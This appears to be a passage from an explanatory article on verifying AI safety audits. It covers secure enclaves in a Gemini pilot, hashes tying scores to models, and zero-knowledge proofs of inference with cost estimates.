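In general, the cloud operator and the chip maker would have to work together to defeat an enclave, unless the hardware or software has a flaw. The pilot's protection was weaker because Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the services that signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. AVERI also knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code that ran Gemini. The assurance that Google couldn't see the questions therefore depended partly on trusting Google. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and plan to work on them. Using another company's cloud and an independent verifier would help a great deal.

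The encryption slows the computing by less than 5%. Coordinating the people involved takes longer. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, 2024) describes a rehearsal with staff from Anthropic and AISI that used an old public model and five rows of public data. With everyone on the same call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including only 71 seconds of waiting for the computers. With a secret model or secret data, lawyers and security teams also have to agree.

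Size is another obstacle. The Gemini pilot ran on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored in one byte each, would need at least 13 such processors just to hold it. The processors would have to exchange encrypted data, and the timing of these exchanges could reveal something about the model's design, according to the paper on the 2024 rehearsal.

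The pilot used a real commercial model and real secret questions, but Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google, AVERI and OpenMined, don't report any scores. The pilot is evidence that two organisations can run such a test, but it gives the public no information about how safe the model is. NIST, the American standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data, and plans to use the research to inform voluntary standards.

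### How much to read into the 3%

The signed report in the example shows which software ran. If it also includes hashes of the weights and the test questions, it ties the score to that exact model and test. The company then can't attach the score to a different model later, and the auditor can't claim to have asked different questions.

Customers may still be using a more permissive model than the one tested. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes that customers also receive signed evidence with each reply, so they can check that the audited model produced it. This would require running the public service in enclaves too.

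Filters make this harder. If the hash covers them, it changes every time the provider adjusts one, and the old audit no longer matches the service. If the hash leaves them out, the provider could switch one off without changing the hash. The parties would need to agree in advance which changes require a new test.

A company could also test many versions and publish only the best score. Trask and colleagues mention a developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and then published the top scorer. An enclave doesn't prevent this, but the two parties could promise before each test to publish the result, whatever it is.

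The quality of the questions is the hardest part to check, because they are secret. For example, 300 of the 1,000 might be rewordings of one idea, or 200 might ask for nothing dangerous. The company can't object to questions it hasn't seen, or challenge a grader who counted a harmless answer as harmful. An independent expert could read a random sample of questions and answers. The auditor could also publish the questions once it stops using them, so that anyone could check them against the hash. Only the expert review is safe for questions that would themselves help someone build a weapon.

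### Proofs that don't need a trusted chip

A company can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. *NanoZK* (2026) describes how this works for a language model. The company publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on a question and produces an answer and a proof. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, and the check would almost certainly fail if the company had used different weights.

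The auditor doesn't need to trust a chip maker or a cloud operator, but both sides need to trust the mathematics behind the proof and the software that implements it, which could have bugs.

A zero-knowledge proof hides the weights from the auditor, but the company has to know the auditor's questions to produce it. Such a proof therefore couldn't replace the enclave in the example.

*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that producing a proof takes much more computation than checking one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested an earlier system called zkLLM on a Llama model with 7 billion weights. Producing a proof took 388 seconds and checking it took about 2. The paper's own method is much faster, but each proof reveals a small part of the weights.

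Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares several by the time they need per weight and per token (a word or part of a word). The last column below applies those rates to estimate the time for 1,000 tokens from a model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. These estimates are rough because the systems ran on different hardware and the time needed may not grow in proportion to model size.

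| System | Picoseconds per weight and token | Hides the weights? | Estimate for 1,000 tokens from the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 30.2 | Yes | About 50 minutes |
| Sable | 0.48 to 0.75 | Not yet | 48 to 75 seconds |
| FlashProve | 0.56 | Yes | About 56 seconds |

At FlashProve's rate, proving the answers to 1,000 questions of this length would take about 16 hours. The company would also have to make the commitment once for each model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which covers models with up to 13 billion weights, reports that this step took about two minutes per billion weights. At that rate, a model with 100 billion weights would need nearly four hours. This is fast enough for an audit, but too slow for proving every reply to customers.

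There seems to be no public example of a real audit that relied on such a proof. Spot checks of a public service might be a good place to start, since a provider can secretly serve a smaller model than the one it advertises. The provider would commit to its model and to the random choices behind each reply, and the auditor would later pick replies at random and demand proofs. If 1% of replies came from a different model, 300 checks would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. The 300 proofs would take less than five hours at FlashProve's rate.
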